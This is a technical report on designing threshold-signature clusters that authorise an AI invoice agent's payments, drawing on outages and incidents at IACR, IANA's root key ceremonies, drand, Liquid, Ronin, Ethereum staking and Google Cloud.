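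A retry should keep the invoice's original serial number, so that the company can't pay twice, but use new one-time values. Many ECDSA protocols prepare these values in advance. An attacker may abort a session to get the signers to reuse them for a different request, which would expose the key. *Common Multi-Party Computation Pitfalls*, an online guide for developers, therefore recommends marking the values as used before signing starts, so that they can't be reused if it fails.

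#### Deciding whom to exclude

In a protocol based on oblivious transfer, unlike in FROST, the check depends on the accuser's secret, so other signers cannot verify the accusation. Each signer should therefore act only on checks it made itself, as the DKLs23 rule allows. If signer 5 falsely accuses signer 4, those two stop working together, but signers 1 to 4 can still form a quorum. If signer 5 does cheat, each of the four honest signers can catch it once and then refuse to work with it.

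A failed check can also have an innocent cause. The developers' guide warns that two honest signers may ban each other if a bug or a difference in software versions gives them different identifiers for the same session. The signers should compare identifiers before any secret calculation begins, so that a mismatch produces a configuration error instead of an accusation.

Messages from outsiders should never count as failures. The Silent Shard audit found that anyone on the network could make a signer abort by sending it a message with a false signature. Trail of Bits recommended discarding such messages and continuing to wait for a genuine one.

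### Whether one signer can shut down the cluster

A strict rule on invalid signatures lets a malicious signer block payments. In a 2-of-2 wallet, either party can already do this by refusing to sign, but the block lasts only as long as the refusal. Under the strict rule, one bad message could lock the wallet permanently.

The objection is much stronger for a 3-of-5 cluster. An attacker normally needs three signers to block payments, but needs only one if any unexplained failure stops the cluster. If each signer has a 1% chance of compromise, as assumed earlier, the chance that an attacker can block all payments rises from about 0.001% to 4.9%.

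This is a good reason to choose a protocol that identifies the signer at fault, since the cluster can then exclude that signer and carry on. It does not justify repeated retries with a protocol that can't, because a signer that can cause repeated failures may be able to use them to steal the key and then sign payments without the cluster.

A company that controls its own verifier also has much less to lose from stopping than a wallet owner does. It can replace the key and pay its invoices a few hours late, while alerts and halt orders keep working. The case for stopping is therefore stronger for most AI agents than for the wallets the evidence comes from.

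#### Proofs and refreshed shares

Requiring proof that a contribution is well formed removes much of the dilemma. In Lindell17, the phone would attach a zero-knowledge proof that its encrypted message follows the rules, without revealing any secret. The server would check this proof before decrypting the message. The result of the check doesn't depend on the server's share, so an attacker learns nothing about the share from a rejection. A flipped bit would then end only that session, and the wallet would remain usable.

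Proofs can also be flawed. The 16-signature attack on GG18/20 works partly by cheating in a proof, and Dfns' *CGGMP21 Vulnerabilities Patched and Explained* reports that a proof in another ECDSA protocol lacked a necessary check. The company should therefore keep the rule on unexplained failures even after it adds proofs. An invalid signature is then more alarming, because the proofs should have prevented it.

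*Fast Two-party Threshold ECDSA with Proactive Security* (Koziel, Gordon and Gentry) offers a way to continue without proofs of this kind. The server hides its share by adding a random multiple of q before encrypting it. This doesn't affect the signature, but it changes the bits the attacker is trying to read. In the toy example, a share of 7 might become 24, which is even, or 41, which is odd. Whenever the server detects a bad message, it picks a new multiple and a new Paillier key, so the attacker can't combine what it learns from successive failures. The wallet's public key stays the same.

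In their benchmark, signing took 16 milliseconds without a refresh and 144 with one. Both parties ran on a single server with no network delay. Even the slower time is acceptable for paying invoices. The security proof relies on a new assumption about Paillier encryption, which Koziel and his co-authors consider plausible and support with a proof in a simplified model. The method covers only two parties, so the company couldn't use it unchanged in its 3-of-5 cluster.

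## Key systems that stopped when too few key holders were available

Few organisations publish what happened when their keys became unavailable, but an association of cryptographers, the operator of the internet's root key and a network that produces random numbers have. All three systems needed several key holders to take part and had no weaker rule ready to fall back on, though only the random-number network uses threshold signatures.

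### An election that nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) elects its board online using Helios, voting software that encrypts each vote. For the 2025 election, IACR named a three-member election committee (IACR, 2025). The members acted as trustees, and all three had to take part in decrypting the result. This 3-of-3 rule applied to threshold decryption, not threshold signing. *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025) quotes IACR's explanation that the rule prevented any two trustees from working out the result or reading individual votes without the third.

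Voting closed on 16 November. Two trustees uploaded their decryption shares, but the third, Moti Yung, had permanently lost his private key. Turner reports in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* that anyone could see on the election's public page that a share was missing. IACR voided the vote on 21 November and immediately started a new one with the same voters and candidates. The new vote closed on 20 December, 34 days after the original closed. A mirror copy of IACR's board page lists officers for 2026 to 2028, which suggests that the rerun worked.

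Losing a decryption key can do more damage than losing a signing key. If the company with the invoice agent loses its signing key, it can install a new public key and have the signers approve the same invoice again. IACR couldn't recover its votes this way because a new key can't decrypt what was encrypted under the old one. The agent's cluster would face the same problem only if it also decrypted data, such as the agent's stored passwords.

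For the rerun, IACR adopted a 2-of-3 rule and wrote clearer procedures for trustees. Yung resigned, and Michel Abdalla replaced him. If each trustee has a 1% chance of losing a key, a 3-of-3 election fails 3.0% of the time and a 2-of-3 election 0.03% of the time. But two trustees can now read the votes, which the original rule was meant to prevent. heise online's *WTF* calls the change a slight weakening. A commenter on *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) proposed 3-of-5 instead. That rule would tolerate two lost keys and still require three trustees to collude, so it seems the better choice if IACR can find two more trustees.

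A trial decryption just before voting opened would also have helped, but only if the trustee had already lost the key by then.

### A safe that would not open

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the addresses that computers use. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that servers looking up names can check the answers they receive. The chain of signatures starts with the root key. IANA, which manages this key, normally holds a ceremony every three months at one of two American sites, where it uses the root key to sign the working keys that the company Verisign will need for the next quarter.

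The whole root key sits inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device. IANA's *KSK Key Management Policy v3.8* requires three of seven outside key holders to activate the device, which then signs by itself, so the result is not a threshold signature. In *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, Hallam-Baker (2020) suggested looking at threshold signatures so that participants in future ceremonies could stay in different places. He expected deployment to take at least five years.

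*Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020) is the operator's account of a stoppage caused by a safe that wouldn't open, rather than by missing people. On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, California, staff were about to replace the safe's lock. The lock indicated that they had entered the right combination, but the bolt didn't move. They couldn't see inside, and they had to consider whether someone had made a mistake with the combination. A locksmith eventually drilled through the lock in about 20 hours of work over two days. The safe's defences against burglars made the job harder.

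Root KSK Ceremony 40 was originally due to start at 21:00 UTC on 12 February (Davies, 2020, *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*). After the repair, the new start time was 00:00 UTC on 16 February, just over three days late (Davies, 2020, *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*). DNSSEC kept working throughout because the ceremony was for keys that Verisign wouldn't need until April. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) also mentions a complete replica site in Culpeper, Virginia, where the ceremony could have taken place if the repair had failed.

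The key holders' travel plans set an earlier deadline than the expiry of the signatures. Davies worried that they would have to fly home before the safe with the broken lock could be opened, leaving too few of them for a quorum. Afterwards, IANA fitted a new lock and made its maintenance sessions more transparent.

The binomial figures for the 3-of-5 cluster leave out this kind of fault because they cover only the availability of signers. A signature may also depend on a coordinator, a network or a locked room. The company should list these dependencies and have a second way to reach each one.

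### A ceremony without its key holders

The next ceremony was due in Culpeper on 23 April 2020. ICANN, which is responsible for IANA's work, had recognised in February that the pandemic might affect it. By the end of March, some participants had withdrawn and others couldn't find flights. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) ranked four options and set conditions for moving from one to the next.

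| Option | Who would take part | When to move to the next option |
|---|---|---|
| A | At least three key holders in person, as usual | If the planned date became too uncertain |
| B | The three key holders living in the US, with no spare | If a ceremony by 8 May looked unlikely |
| C | Staff and contractors near Los Angeles, without the required key holders in person | If no ceremony could take place by 19 June |
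| D | Nobody, because IANA would stop signing the root | None |

Without a ceremony, the existing signatures would have expired in July. Servers that check DNSSEC would then have rejected correct answers, and users around the world would have lost access to websites. The system would therefore have failed closed after a delay of several months, but it had no safe state to fail into. Under option D, ICANN would have deliberately failed open by asking operators everywhere to switch off DNSSEC checking. It expected widespread outages even then, because it couldn't reach every operator.

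ICANN chose option C. The hardware needed three credentials, and four of the seven key holders sent theirs to four staff members. Domain Incite reports that the key holders used opaque wrapping and tamper-evident bags. The ceremony took place on the planned date but was moved to El Segundo. The key holders joined by private video call and could interrupt, while the public watched a live stream.

The hardware still required three credentials, but employees of one operator now held four. This exceeded the limit of t − 1 signers that any one organisation may control. The verifier in the invoice agent's cluster would not detect such a handover.

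When IANA first suggested in March that it might use the credentials without their holders, Myasoedov (2020) warned on a mailing list that this would "shatter confidence" in the model. Davies (2020), in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, replied that trust also rested on openness and outside audits. His answer suits the root key, which is designed mainly to prevent undetected access, because the operator can replace a key it knows was misused. It would suit payments less well, because the money may be gone by the time an auditor notices the misuse.

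The two sites' design allowed emergency ceremonies without the usual key holders, but nobody had clearly defined when this exception applied. ICANN revised its rules on 6 April, and its board approved the plan only a week before the ceremony. ICANN had time for this because the existing signatures lasted until the end of June. If a cluster's permissions last 10 minutes, the company won't have that time, so it should decide the conditions for any emergency procedure in advance.

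### Signing in advance

At the April ceremony, IANA signed material for three quarters instead of one. The table shows the number of days from each ceremony to the end of the last quarter it covered, based on dates from IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*.

| Ceremony | Period covered | Days until the signed material ran out |
|---|---|---|
| 16 February 2020 | April to June 2020 | 136 |
| 23 April 2020 | July 2020 to March 2021 | 343 |
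| 11 February 2021 | April to December 2021 | 324 |
| 14 October 2021 | January to March 2022 | 169 |

Signing three quarters ahead allowed IANA to go 294 days without another ceremony while travel remained difficult. IANA did this again in February 2021, then went back to signing one quarter at a time in October.

Each quarter has nine slots of about 10 days, and each slot has its own signed bundle of keys with a start time and an expiry time (CircleID, 2023). Neighbouring bundles overlap by at least five days. To sign nine months ahead in April 2020, IANA therefore produced 27 bundles rather than one signature lasting the whole period. ICANN held the later bundles back and released them a quarter at a time. Pavez (2020) announced that the last set had gone to Verisign on 16 November.

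Davies says that IANA weighed the risk of missing a ceremony against the risk of creating signatures so far ahead. Signing early gives a thief longer to steal a working key, because the keys for later quarters must already exist when the root key signs them. A stolen working key also keeps its valid signature until the bundle expires, even after the theft is discovered. Holding back later bundles helps because the operator can destroy them before they come into use, but replacing them still requires another ceremony.

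The invoice agent's cluster could do something similar by signing 30 daily permissions, each with a 5,000-euro limit. A custodian outside the cluster would release one each morning. The agent could then work for up to 30 days without a quorum, and the custodian could stop it by withholding the next permission. Anyone who stole the whole set could spend up to 150,000 euros, though only 5,000 a day, so the company would have some time to halt the payments. The signers could also no longer stop the agent by refusing to renew its permission.

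When IANA signs keys months ahead, it knows which keys it is signing, but the company doesn't know what invoices it will receive next month. The company's signers can check a fixed monthly rent in advance, including the amount and the landlord's account. For most other payments, they can set only a spending limit and a list of approved suppliers, so they don't check each invoice. Signing ahead therefore works well for predictable payments but is a poor substitute for the quorum's judgement on new ones.

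### A randomness beacon that stops and catches up

drand is software that lets a group of machines publish random numbers at regular intervals, for uses such as public lotteries. A group of organisations called the League of Entropy runs the main public network. For each number, at least t members jointly sign a message, and the random value comes from their signature. If fewer than t can sign, the next number doesn't appear. drand resembles the agent's cluster more closely than the root key does, because its members are machines that sign automatically around the clock.

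Randamu, the company that develops drand, describes a network in which 11 of 21 members had to sign. While phasing this network out, the League decided to reduce it to 14 members with a threshold of 8. This change would lower the number of missing members needed to block signing from 11 to 7.

The replacement network produces a number every 3 seconds and has a catch-up period of 2 seconds. After an outage, its members produce the missed numbers every 2 seconds until they are back on schedule. New numbers still come due every 3 seconds, so the backlog shrinks by only one every 6 seconds. After a 45-minute outage, the network would be 900 numbers behind and would need 90 minutes to catch up.

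Three of drand's test networks stopped for about 45 minutes in total on 21 February 2024. According to *Post-mortem following testnet outage on 21st of February* (McClurg, 2024), the operators abandoned a planned ceremony to move to a new version after finding several bugs one after another. A fourth test network remained fairly stable. The bugs affected software that the members shared, so adding members would probably not have helped.

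In its review of the outage, drand (2024) concluded that the developers should have made many small releases instead of one large one. It also reported that members were tired of ceremonies that required everyone to be online at once. The new version would let them join at any time over a week. This flexibility is useful for any cluster that depends on volunteers or busy staff, who may be less willing to attend each time.

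### How often such systems stop

A copy of drand's status page from June 2026 gives 100.0% uptime for the main network over the previous 90 days. If the page rounds to one decimal place, there could still have been an outage of up to 65 minutes, longer than the one on the test networks. The published numbers can't be used to rule this out, because the network produces the missed numbers when it catches up after an outage. That would take an independent record of when each number appeared. However, applications that wait for a new number every few seconds would probably notice a long outage.

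A network can also have perfect uptime while its software has a serious weakness. *drand v2.0 security post-mortem* (McClurg, 2025) describes a flaw that a League member reported on 18 February 2025. Randamu released a fix the next day, but the software had contained the flaw since June 2024. McClurg rates its potential impact as very high but is confident that nobody exploited it on a major network, because an attack would have been immediately obvious. Operators rarely publish near misses like this.

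IANA keeps an unusually complete record of its ceremonies, including videos, logs and annotated scripts. Davies reports that in the ten years before 2020, staff solved every problem on the day and never needed the following day, which they kept in reserve. One of the first 41 ceremonies (2.4%) missed its reserve day. With so few ceremonies, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 0.1% to 13%. The count also excludes smaller faults that staff fixed during a ceremony, some of which may have come close to stopping it.

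These cases don't support the 1% fault rate used in the earlier calculations, or any other figure. IACR's failure appeared on a public web page and IANA had invited outsiders to its ceremony, so neither could easily have hidden the problem. A company has little reason to disclose that its private signing cluster stopped for an hour.

### Starting again after a stop

IACR had to discard its first election and repeat it, whereas IANA could repair the safe and carry on with the same ceremony. drand works through its backlog automatically. The invoice agent shouldn't do the same, because an old payment request may no longer be correct. Someone may have paid an urgent invoice by hand during the outage, or a supplier may have cancelled one. It is safer to let old requests expire and have the agent check each invoice again before it asks for a new permission. As with any retry, the new request should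 keep the original serial number, and staff should record any invoice they paid by hand.

A backlog can also put pressure on the signers. Suppose the agent makes 20 requests an hour and the signers can properly check 30. After a three-hour outage, 60 requests are waiting, and the signers need six hours to clear the backlog because new requests keep arriving. Signers who rush will probably check less carefully, so the company should put urgent payments first and accept that the others will be late.

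Both the election and the February ceremony could wait, because members could vote again a month later and the root's existing signatures were valid for weeks more. Neither case involved an agent stopped halfway through a payment. Before restarting such an agent, staff need to compare its log with the bank's records and decide whether to finish the payment or return the money.

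## Key systems that allowed signing with fewer keys

IACR, IANA and drand could all wait for their key holders or start again. The owners of a bitcoin wallet can't do either if they lose too many keys, so the designers of Liquid, the network that ROAST's developers had in mind, built in a way to sign with fewer keys. Other systems allowed this by accident, because nobody withdrew a temporary permission or because an old copy of a key still worked.

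### Liquid's emergency keys

Liquid is a sidechain, a separate ledger whose coins (L-BTC) represent bitcoin held in reserve. Users can exchange L-BTC for the same amount of bitcoin from the reserve, which is called a peg-out. Fifteen companies run the signing machines. Each machine holds one complete key in a hardware security module, and any 11 of them can move the reserve, so this is a multi-signature rule.

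If the companies permanently lost five of the 15 keys, the remaining ten would be too few to spend the reserve. Back (2020) explains in *Patching the Liquid Timelock Issue* that his company, Blockstream, which develops Liquid, holds three emergency keys offline in different parts of the world. Any two of them can recover the money if the network stops for long enough.

Bitcoin itself enforces the wait, called a timelock. Any 11 of the 15 ordinary keys can spend a coin in the reserve at any time, while two of the three emergency keys can spend it only once it has stayed in place for a set number of blocks. The signing machines restart the count by sending the coin back to the reserve, and as long as they do this on time, the emergency keys can't spend it. If the quorum stops signing for long enough, the emergency keys become usable, whereas an agent with an expiring permission would lose its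 authority.

### The timelock that ran out in June 2020

On 25 June 2020, while the Liquid network was running normally, the timelock expired on a coin worth 870 bitcoin, or about $8 million. Blockstream could have used two of its own keys to take the coin, which made up about two fifths of Liquid's reserve of just over 2,000 bitcoin. The signing machines then moved the coin in the usual way, and nobody lost anything.

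Back puts the exposure at 40 minutes. CoinDesk (2020) reports about an hour, citing James Prestwich, the developer who disclosed the problem. Bitcoin produces a block roughly every ten minutes, so the figures differ by only about two blocks, possibly because of rounding or counting between different blocks. The discrepancy over the timelock's length is more important. According to Liquid's documentation, quoted by CoinDesk, the emergency keys would work only after the network had been down for 30 days. But this coin had been waiting for only 14 days, since 11 June, which matches the safety margin Back gives for the design.

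The cause was that the hardware modules and the servers around them were set to different timelock values, so the machines sometimes refreshed a coin shortly after its timelock expired instead of before.

Blockstream already knew about the fault. A full repair required installing new firmware by hand in the hardware modules at each site. Earlier in 2020 the company had given this low priority because the sums at risk were small, any update could cause downtime, and a larger upgrade due later would fix the problem. But the amount of bitcoin sent to Liquid had grown about twentyfold since December, and pandemic lockdowns then made site visits almost impossible.

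After the disclosure, Blockstream changed the server software instead and had it running on four machines by 3 July. One or two would have been enough, and Back says that five would give the most redundancy possible. A quorum needs 11 of the 15 machines and so leaves out at most four, which means that it always includes at least one of any five. The drawback of the workaround was that, if the network stopped, the emergency keys could start to work after 7 days instead of 14.

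Back stressed that the money remained secure because nobody had ever accessed the emergency keys. That assurance depends on Blockstream's conduct, which the 11-of-15 rule is supposed to make irrelevant. Prestwich called the keys an "administrator backdoor", which is harsh but accurate for those 40 to 60 minutes.

The delay worked as intended when Liquid lost its quorum. During a planned upgrade on 4 October 2021, the signing software detected a mismatch between two values and shut down on six machines. The other nine reported errors but kept running, two short of a quorum. Liquid Network explains that nobody could install the patch remotely, so signing resumed only after about 22 hours. The emergency keys could not have been used that soon, and the operators repaired the normal system without them.

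### Eleven valid signatures for coins that should not have existed

On 6 September 2026, Liquid paid out almost its whole reserve with a full quorum. Nobody stole a signing key or used the emergency keys. According to Protos' *How 4,000 BTC walked out of Blockstream’s Liquid Network*, the transaction carried exactly 11 valid signatures on each of the 83 coins it spent.

The fault lay in how Liquid checks hidden amounts. The network conceals the size of each payment but lets anyone confirm that total inputs equal total outputs. With that check alone, someone could spend 10 coins, create outputs of 4,010 and −4,000, which still total 10, and abandon the negative one (Narula, 2026). Liquid therefore also requires a range proof, which shows that a hidden amount isn't negative.

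Range proofs are slow to check, so each machine kept a list of those it had already accepted. Bitquery's *Liquid Network hack* explains that the software identified each entry by joining four pieces of data and hashing the result, without marking where one piece ended and the next began. For example, "12" and "3" join to make "123", as do "1" and "23". An attacker could get one valid proof accepted and then submit different data that gave the same result when joined, which the machines would accept without checking. Bitquery found the same proof planted 68 times over 14 hours, presumably to get it onto every machine's list. CertiK's *Liquid Network Incident Analysis* (2026) describes the same flaw.

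The attacker created about 4,000 L-BTC at 13:53 UTC and sent them to SideSwap, a company authorised to make peg-outs for customers. The reserve paid out 3,996 bitcoin, worth about $320 million, at 14:28. Sawinyh (2026), in *Liquid Network*, reports that the signing hardware had checked that the payment went to an approved address and that someone had destroyed the same amount of L-BTC. Both were true, but the ledger software was responsible for checking whether those L-BTC should have existed, and it had already wrongly accepted them.

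Because every signer ran the same faulty check, a 15-of-15 rule would have given no more protection than 11-of-15. Running different software on some signers might have helped. At least one outside operator's node rejected the block containing the false coins, but it had no vote on the payment. If five of the 15 signers had run software that rejected the block, the other ten could not have reached a quorum. In the invoice agent's 3-of-5 cluster, three signers would need a sound independent check to be sure of stopping a bad payment that the other two approve. Under a 4-of-5 rule, two would be enough.

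Gizmodo reports that a developer traced the flaw to a recent update meant to fix an older flaw. Bitquery, however, lists the signers as using an April release without that update. Narula supports Gizmodo's account, saying that older versions lacked the flaw. Gizmodo also quotes another developer, Michael Folkson, who called Liquid "effectively single sig" because whoever writes the validation code can move the money. This slightly overstates the risk, since the operators install updates themselves and could refuse one. But if they install whatever they receive, the software supplier is a weaker point that the 11-of-15 rule doesn't account for.

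#### Limits that could have held the payment

The request to withdraw 95% of the reserve was visible, even though the false coins were not. Narula reports that SideSwap later acknowledged it should have checked the size, speed and origin of withdrawals. If the signers had applied a size limit before signing, it would have held this transaction for review. Sawinyh doubts that a rule pausing suspicious withdrawals would have saved any money, because a single transaction did nearly all the damage, but that reasoning applies only to a rule that reacts after the reserve has fallen.

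The signers also approved two smaller payouts, of 4.14 and 1.02 bitcoin, in the next two and a half hours. An outside researcher raised the first public alarm almost four hours after the large payment, and Liquid issued a statement two hours later. A one-day wait for large withdrawals would have left time for both before the money moved, although someone would still have had to notice the pending request. Liquid made its operators wait three days to change the list of approved addresses, but they could send nearly all the funds to an approved address in minutes.

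#### A restart in stages

Blockstream's *Liquid Security Incident* (2026) shows that the operators first disabled the bridge nodes, through which new transactions reach the network. They then restored one function at a time.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 September | Bridge nodes go offline and exchanges suspend L-BTC transfers |
| 7 September | Block production stops, and the attacker returns 3,400 bitcoin |
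| 9 September | Blockstream releases corrected software, and empty blocks resume |
| 10 September | Users can send transactions again, but direct peg-outs stay closed |
| Late September | Peg-outs remain suspended during an outside audit |
| 3 November | Liquid announces that the reserve again covers every L-BTC |

The dates for blocks and transactions come from The Block's *Liquid Network restores full bitcoin backing following $320 million exploit* (2026). Adrian, in *Liquid-Neustart nach 4.000-BTC-Exploit*, also says transactions returned on 10 September, about ten hours after a notice that the network was producing empty blocks. Narula first mentions limited transactions in her log on 18 September, which may be when she recorded the change.

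The empty blocks let the operators confirm that signing worked before any money could move. Peg-outs came last because they were the only irreversible step. The attacker kept about 600 bitcoin and demanded a 10% reward. Blockstream refused and covered the shortfall with its own bitcoin. By November some peg-outs had resumed, though The Block notes that Liquid had not said whether it had lifted the remaining restrictions.

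The invoice company could restart in the same order. Its signers would first sign test requests that the bank connection ignores, then small payments to known suppliers, and only later large payments or payments to new suppliers.

### Ronin's forgotten delegation

Ronin is a sidechain that the games company Sky Mavis built for its game Axie Infinity. In early 2022 it had nine signers, called validators, and any five could approve a withdrawal. Sky Mavis ran four of the nine, so gaining one more, even briefly, would have let it approve withdrawals alone.

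According to Sky Mavis's account of the theft, Ronin had so many users in November 2021 that the company asked for help distributing free transactions. The Axie DAO, an organisation of Axie users that ran a fifth validator, allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody removed the permission.

On 23 March 2022, attackers who had broken into Sky Mavis's systems used its four keys and obtained the fifth signature through the old permission. They took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC (a digital currency tied to the dollar), together worth roughly $600 million. Sky Mavis discovered the theft six days later, after a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether.

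Ronin's rule still required five signatures, and the verifier counted them correctly. But the delegation reduced the number of organisations an attacker had to break into from two to one. It had been set up for convenience and stayed in place for about three months after it was no longer needed. If the permission had lapsed automatically at the end of December, the attackers would have needed to compromise another validator.

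Sky Mavis responded by raising the threshold from five of the nine validators to eight. Before the change, an attacker needed five validators either to steal money or to block every withdrawal. Afterwards, an attacker needed eight to steal but only two to block. Raising the threshold is a sensible emergency measure after a theft, but it makes outages more likely. Removing the old permission and spreading the validators among more organisations addresses the cause more directly.

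### Ethereum validators and the second copy of a key

An Ethereum validator is an account that helps to confirm transactions and puts up at least 32 ether as a deposit. It must sign a vote once per epoch, which lasts 6.4 minutes. Some owners divide the validator's key among several operators, often under a 3-of-4 rule, so that the validator keeps voting when one operator fails. SSV is one network that organises these groups of operators, called clusters. If two of the four operators fail, the cluster cannot produce a signature and the validator misses its votes.

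The penalty for missing votes is small. Ethereum calculates it from a base reward, which for a 32-ether validator is

32 × 64 × 10⁹ / √T

per epoch, where T is the total amount staked by all validators. Both the result and T are in gwei, or billionths of an ether. With 35 million ether staked, roughly the total in September 2025, the base reward is about 10,900 gwei. A timely, correct vote earns 54/64 of this, while a missed vote earns nothing and costs a penalty of 40/64.

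Signing two conflicting votes is a much more serious offence than missing votes, because it could help someone create two versions of the ledger. Anyone can submit the two signatures as proof, and Ethereum then slashes the validator, taking part of its deposit and expelling it. Since an upgrade in May 2025, the initial penalty has been 1/4,096 of the deposit, or 0.0078 ether. The validator also pays the penalty for missed votes for another 8,192 epochs, about 36 days, which adds 0.056 ether. A further charge depends on how many other validators Ethereum slashes around the same time.

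| Event, for a 32-ether validator | Penalty in ether | Rewards missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster below threshold for an hour | 0.00006 | 0.00009 | 0.00015 |
| Cluster below threshold for a day | 0.0015 | 0.0021 | 0.0036 |
| Slashed together with 38 others | 0.067 | 0.076 | 0.14 |
| The same slashing before May 2025 | 1.06 | 0.076 | 1.13 |

Being slashed therefore costs about as much as 40 days offline, down from about 310 days before the upgrade. These figures apply when the rest of the network is healthy. If more than a third of all validators are offline, the penalties for being offline grow. If a third are slashed at about the same time, each slashed validator can lose its whole deposit.

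Keeping a second working copy of the key in case the cluster fails would lose the owner money if it caused more than one slashing in about 180 years, even if it removed all downtime. With the 1% fault rate used earlier, a 3-of-4 cluster is down for about five hours a year, which costs 0.0008 ether.

#### The slashings of September 2025

On 10 September 2025, Ethereum slashed 39 validators linked to SSV operators. SSV said its protocol had worked correctly and that the same keys had also been active outside its clusters. It connected one group to maintenance by the staking company Ankr. Another case involved a cluster that its owner had moved from the provider Allnodes about two months earlier.

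The Allnodes case looks like the result of a migration, since a copy of the key left in the old setup could still have been used to vote. The Ankr case looks like an operating mistake during maintenance. It is unclear whether anyone had kept the second copy as a standby, so the incident is weak evidence about planned fallbacks, but it is better evidence that a second copy is dangerous whatever the reason for keeping it.

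The cluster's safeguards didn't cover the other copy of the key, which was outside the cluster. Operators in a cluster agree on each vote before they sign and keep a record of what they signed, which prevents conflicts among themselves. But anyone with a complete key left over from before the owner divided it can sign without the operators' agreement, and the resulting signatures look exactly like the cluster's.

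Some validator programs reduce this risk by listening for a few epochs before they start to sign, and they stop if they detect votes from their own key. Waiting three epochs costs about 0.00005 ether, nearly 3,000 times less than being slashed. This check can't detect a copy that is switched off at the time.

If the invoice company used to sign payments with one key, it shouldn't divide that key among its five signers, because an old copy might survive in a backup and anyone who found it could sign alone. The signers should create a new key jointly, and the verifier should stop accepting the old one, so that copies the company never finds can't be used to authorise payments.

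### When an emergency path is justified

The best argument for an emergency path is that it can prevent permanent loss. Without one, losing five keys would have made all the bitcoin in Liquid's reserve unrecoverable. A validator that misses votes loses only a few cents to a few dollars a day, and Ronin's users could have waited or paid for their transactions. Neither problem justified giving one party more signing power.

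The invoice company is closer to the validator than to Liquid, because losing its signing key doesn't cost it the money. It needs an emergency way to replace the key, but not one to approve payments. Here is how the weaker paths measure up against five conditions that would make such a path safer:

| Condition | Liquid's emergency keys in 2020 | Ronin's delegation | Second copies of Ethereum keys |
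|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before use | Yes, but it ran out while the network was healthy | None | None |
| Public notice | In the documentation, but no warning when the path opened | No alert when attackers used it | None |
| Narrow scope | No, two keys could send an expired coin anywhere | No, it also worked for withdrawals | No, a copy could sign any vote |
| Expiry | No end date | None | None |
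| Testing | Nobody had accessed the keys | Nobody confirmed that the permission had ended | No effective check for another copy |

The delay should be longer than any outage the company could expect to repair. Liquid's signers were back after 22 hours and IANA's ceremony was three days late, so a week seems reasonable for replacing a key. Liquid has apparently lengthened its own delay since 2020. Protos gives 8,064 blocks, or about 56 days, while Sawinyh gives 28 days. The Protos figure is probably more reliable because Bitcoin enforces the delay in blocks.

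Suppose the company gives emergency keys to three people outside the cluster and requires two of them to replace the signing key. At the 1% rate used earlier, a thief is about 30 times as likely to obtain two of these keys as three of the five ordinary shares. The seven-day delay makes up for this as long as every valid signature from the cluster restarts it, because the thief would then have to keep three signers offline for the full week while staff received alerts about failed renewals.

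Under that rule, an intruder who controls three signers could keep the emergency keys from ever working by signing something every day. The verifier should therefore ignore the cluster's signatures when counting the week if a halt order is in force. Two honest signers could then halt the agent and let the week run out. To exploit this exception, an attacker would need two halt keys and two emergency keys, and would still have to go unnoticed for a week.

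Notice has to reach people who can object. The verifier should send an alert when the week begins, daily until it ends, and when someone submits a replacement key. Liquid's documentation described the emergency keys, but users learned from an outsider in June 2020 that the keys had briefly become usable.

Giving emergency keys a narrow scope limits the harm if the other safeguards fail. The company's emergency keys would only be able to install one new public key, and all payments would stay blocked until the new cluster had signed a test request. The emergency keys' authority should lapse after one use. Any delegation between signers should also have an end date that the verifier enforces, because Ronin's delegation would end only if somebody remembered to remove it.

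The company should test that the emergency path opens when needed and stays closed otherwise. A yearly exercise on a copy of the verifier would show whether two emergency key holders can still find and use their keys, which seems worth checking given IACR's lost key. In 2020, Liquid's emergency path opened too early. A daily check of the time left on each coin's timelock would have given warning before two keys could spend 870 bitcoin.

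## What outages of other authorisation services show

Google's cloud, web browsers and Waymo's driverless taxis all rely on checks that don't use threshold signatures. When those checks were unavailable, Google's cloud refused requests, browsers generally let connections through, and some of Waymo's cars waited in the road.

### A quota check that stopped Google Cloud

Google Cloud uses a component called Service Control to check whether each caller is allowed to make a request and is within its usage quota. On 12 June 2025, Service Control crashed in every region at about the same time, and Google's services rejected requests that they would normally have accepted.

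Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's full report on the incident. Two weeks before the outage, Google had added code for a new quota check. It installed this one region at a time, but the faulty part didn't run until a matching policy arrived. On 12 June, Google's systems copied a policy with blank fields to every region within seconds. The code couldn't handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed, restarted and crashed again.

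Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had switched off the new check everywhere within 40, which ended the refusals by letting requests skip it. In one large region, recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because the restarting copies of Service Control all queried the same database at once and overloaded it.

Google (2025) put the outage at 3 hours and listed more than 70 affected cloud products, including those that manage access rights and encryption keys. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) gives 7 hours and 27 minutes, because it counts until the last product recovered. Parametrix's *GCP Outage June 2025* (2025) reports problems at about 16% of the more than 7,000 online service providers the company monitors. Ventrata, a Google customer, had trouble taking orders and payments on the web. Computing resources customers already had running were unaffected, much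 as an agent can keep using a permission it already holds.

Google took about an hour to post its first notice because its status page had also failed. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too.

### Which checks can fail open

Google promised to divide Service Control into isolated parts that fail open. It didn't distinguish in that promise between checks that manage usage and checks that protect security, though it partly makes that distinction in its instructions to developers.

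Google Cloud's *Rate Limiting* tells services to accept all requests if the quota check is unavailable. Most callers are well below their limits, so the check would have let them through anyway. Google returns a few false errors on purpose to keep developers from depending on the quota check. Google Cloud's *Admission Control* covers the checks on a caller's identity, access rights, billing status and record of abuse, and doesn't tell services to accept all requests when those checks are unavailable. Google Cloud's *Troubleshooting* leaves developers to decide whether their service accepts or refuses requests when it can't reach Service Control at all.

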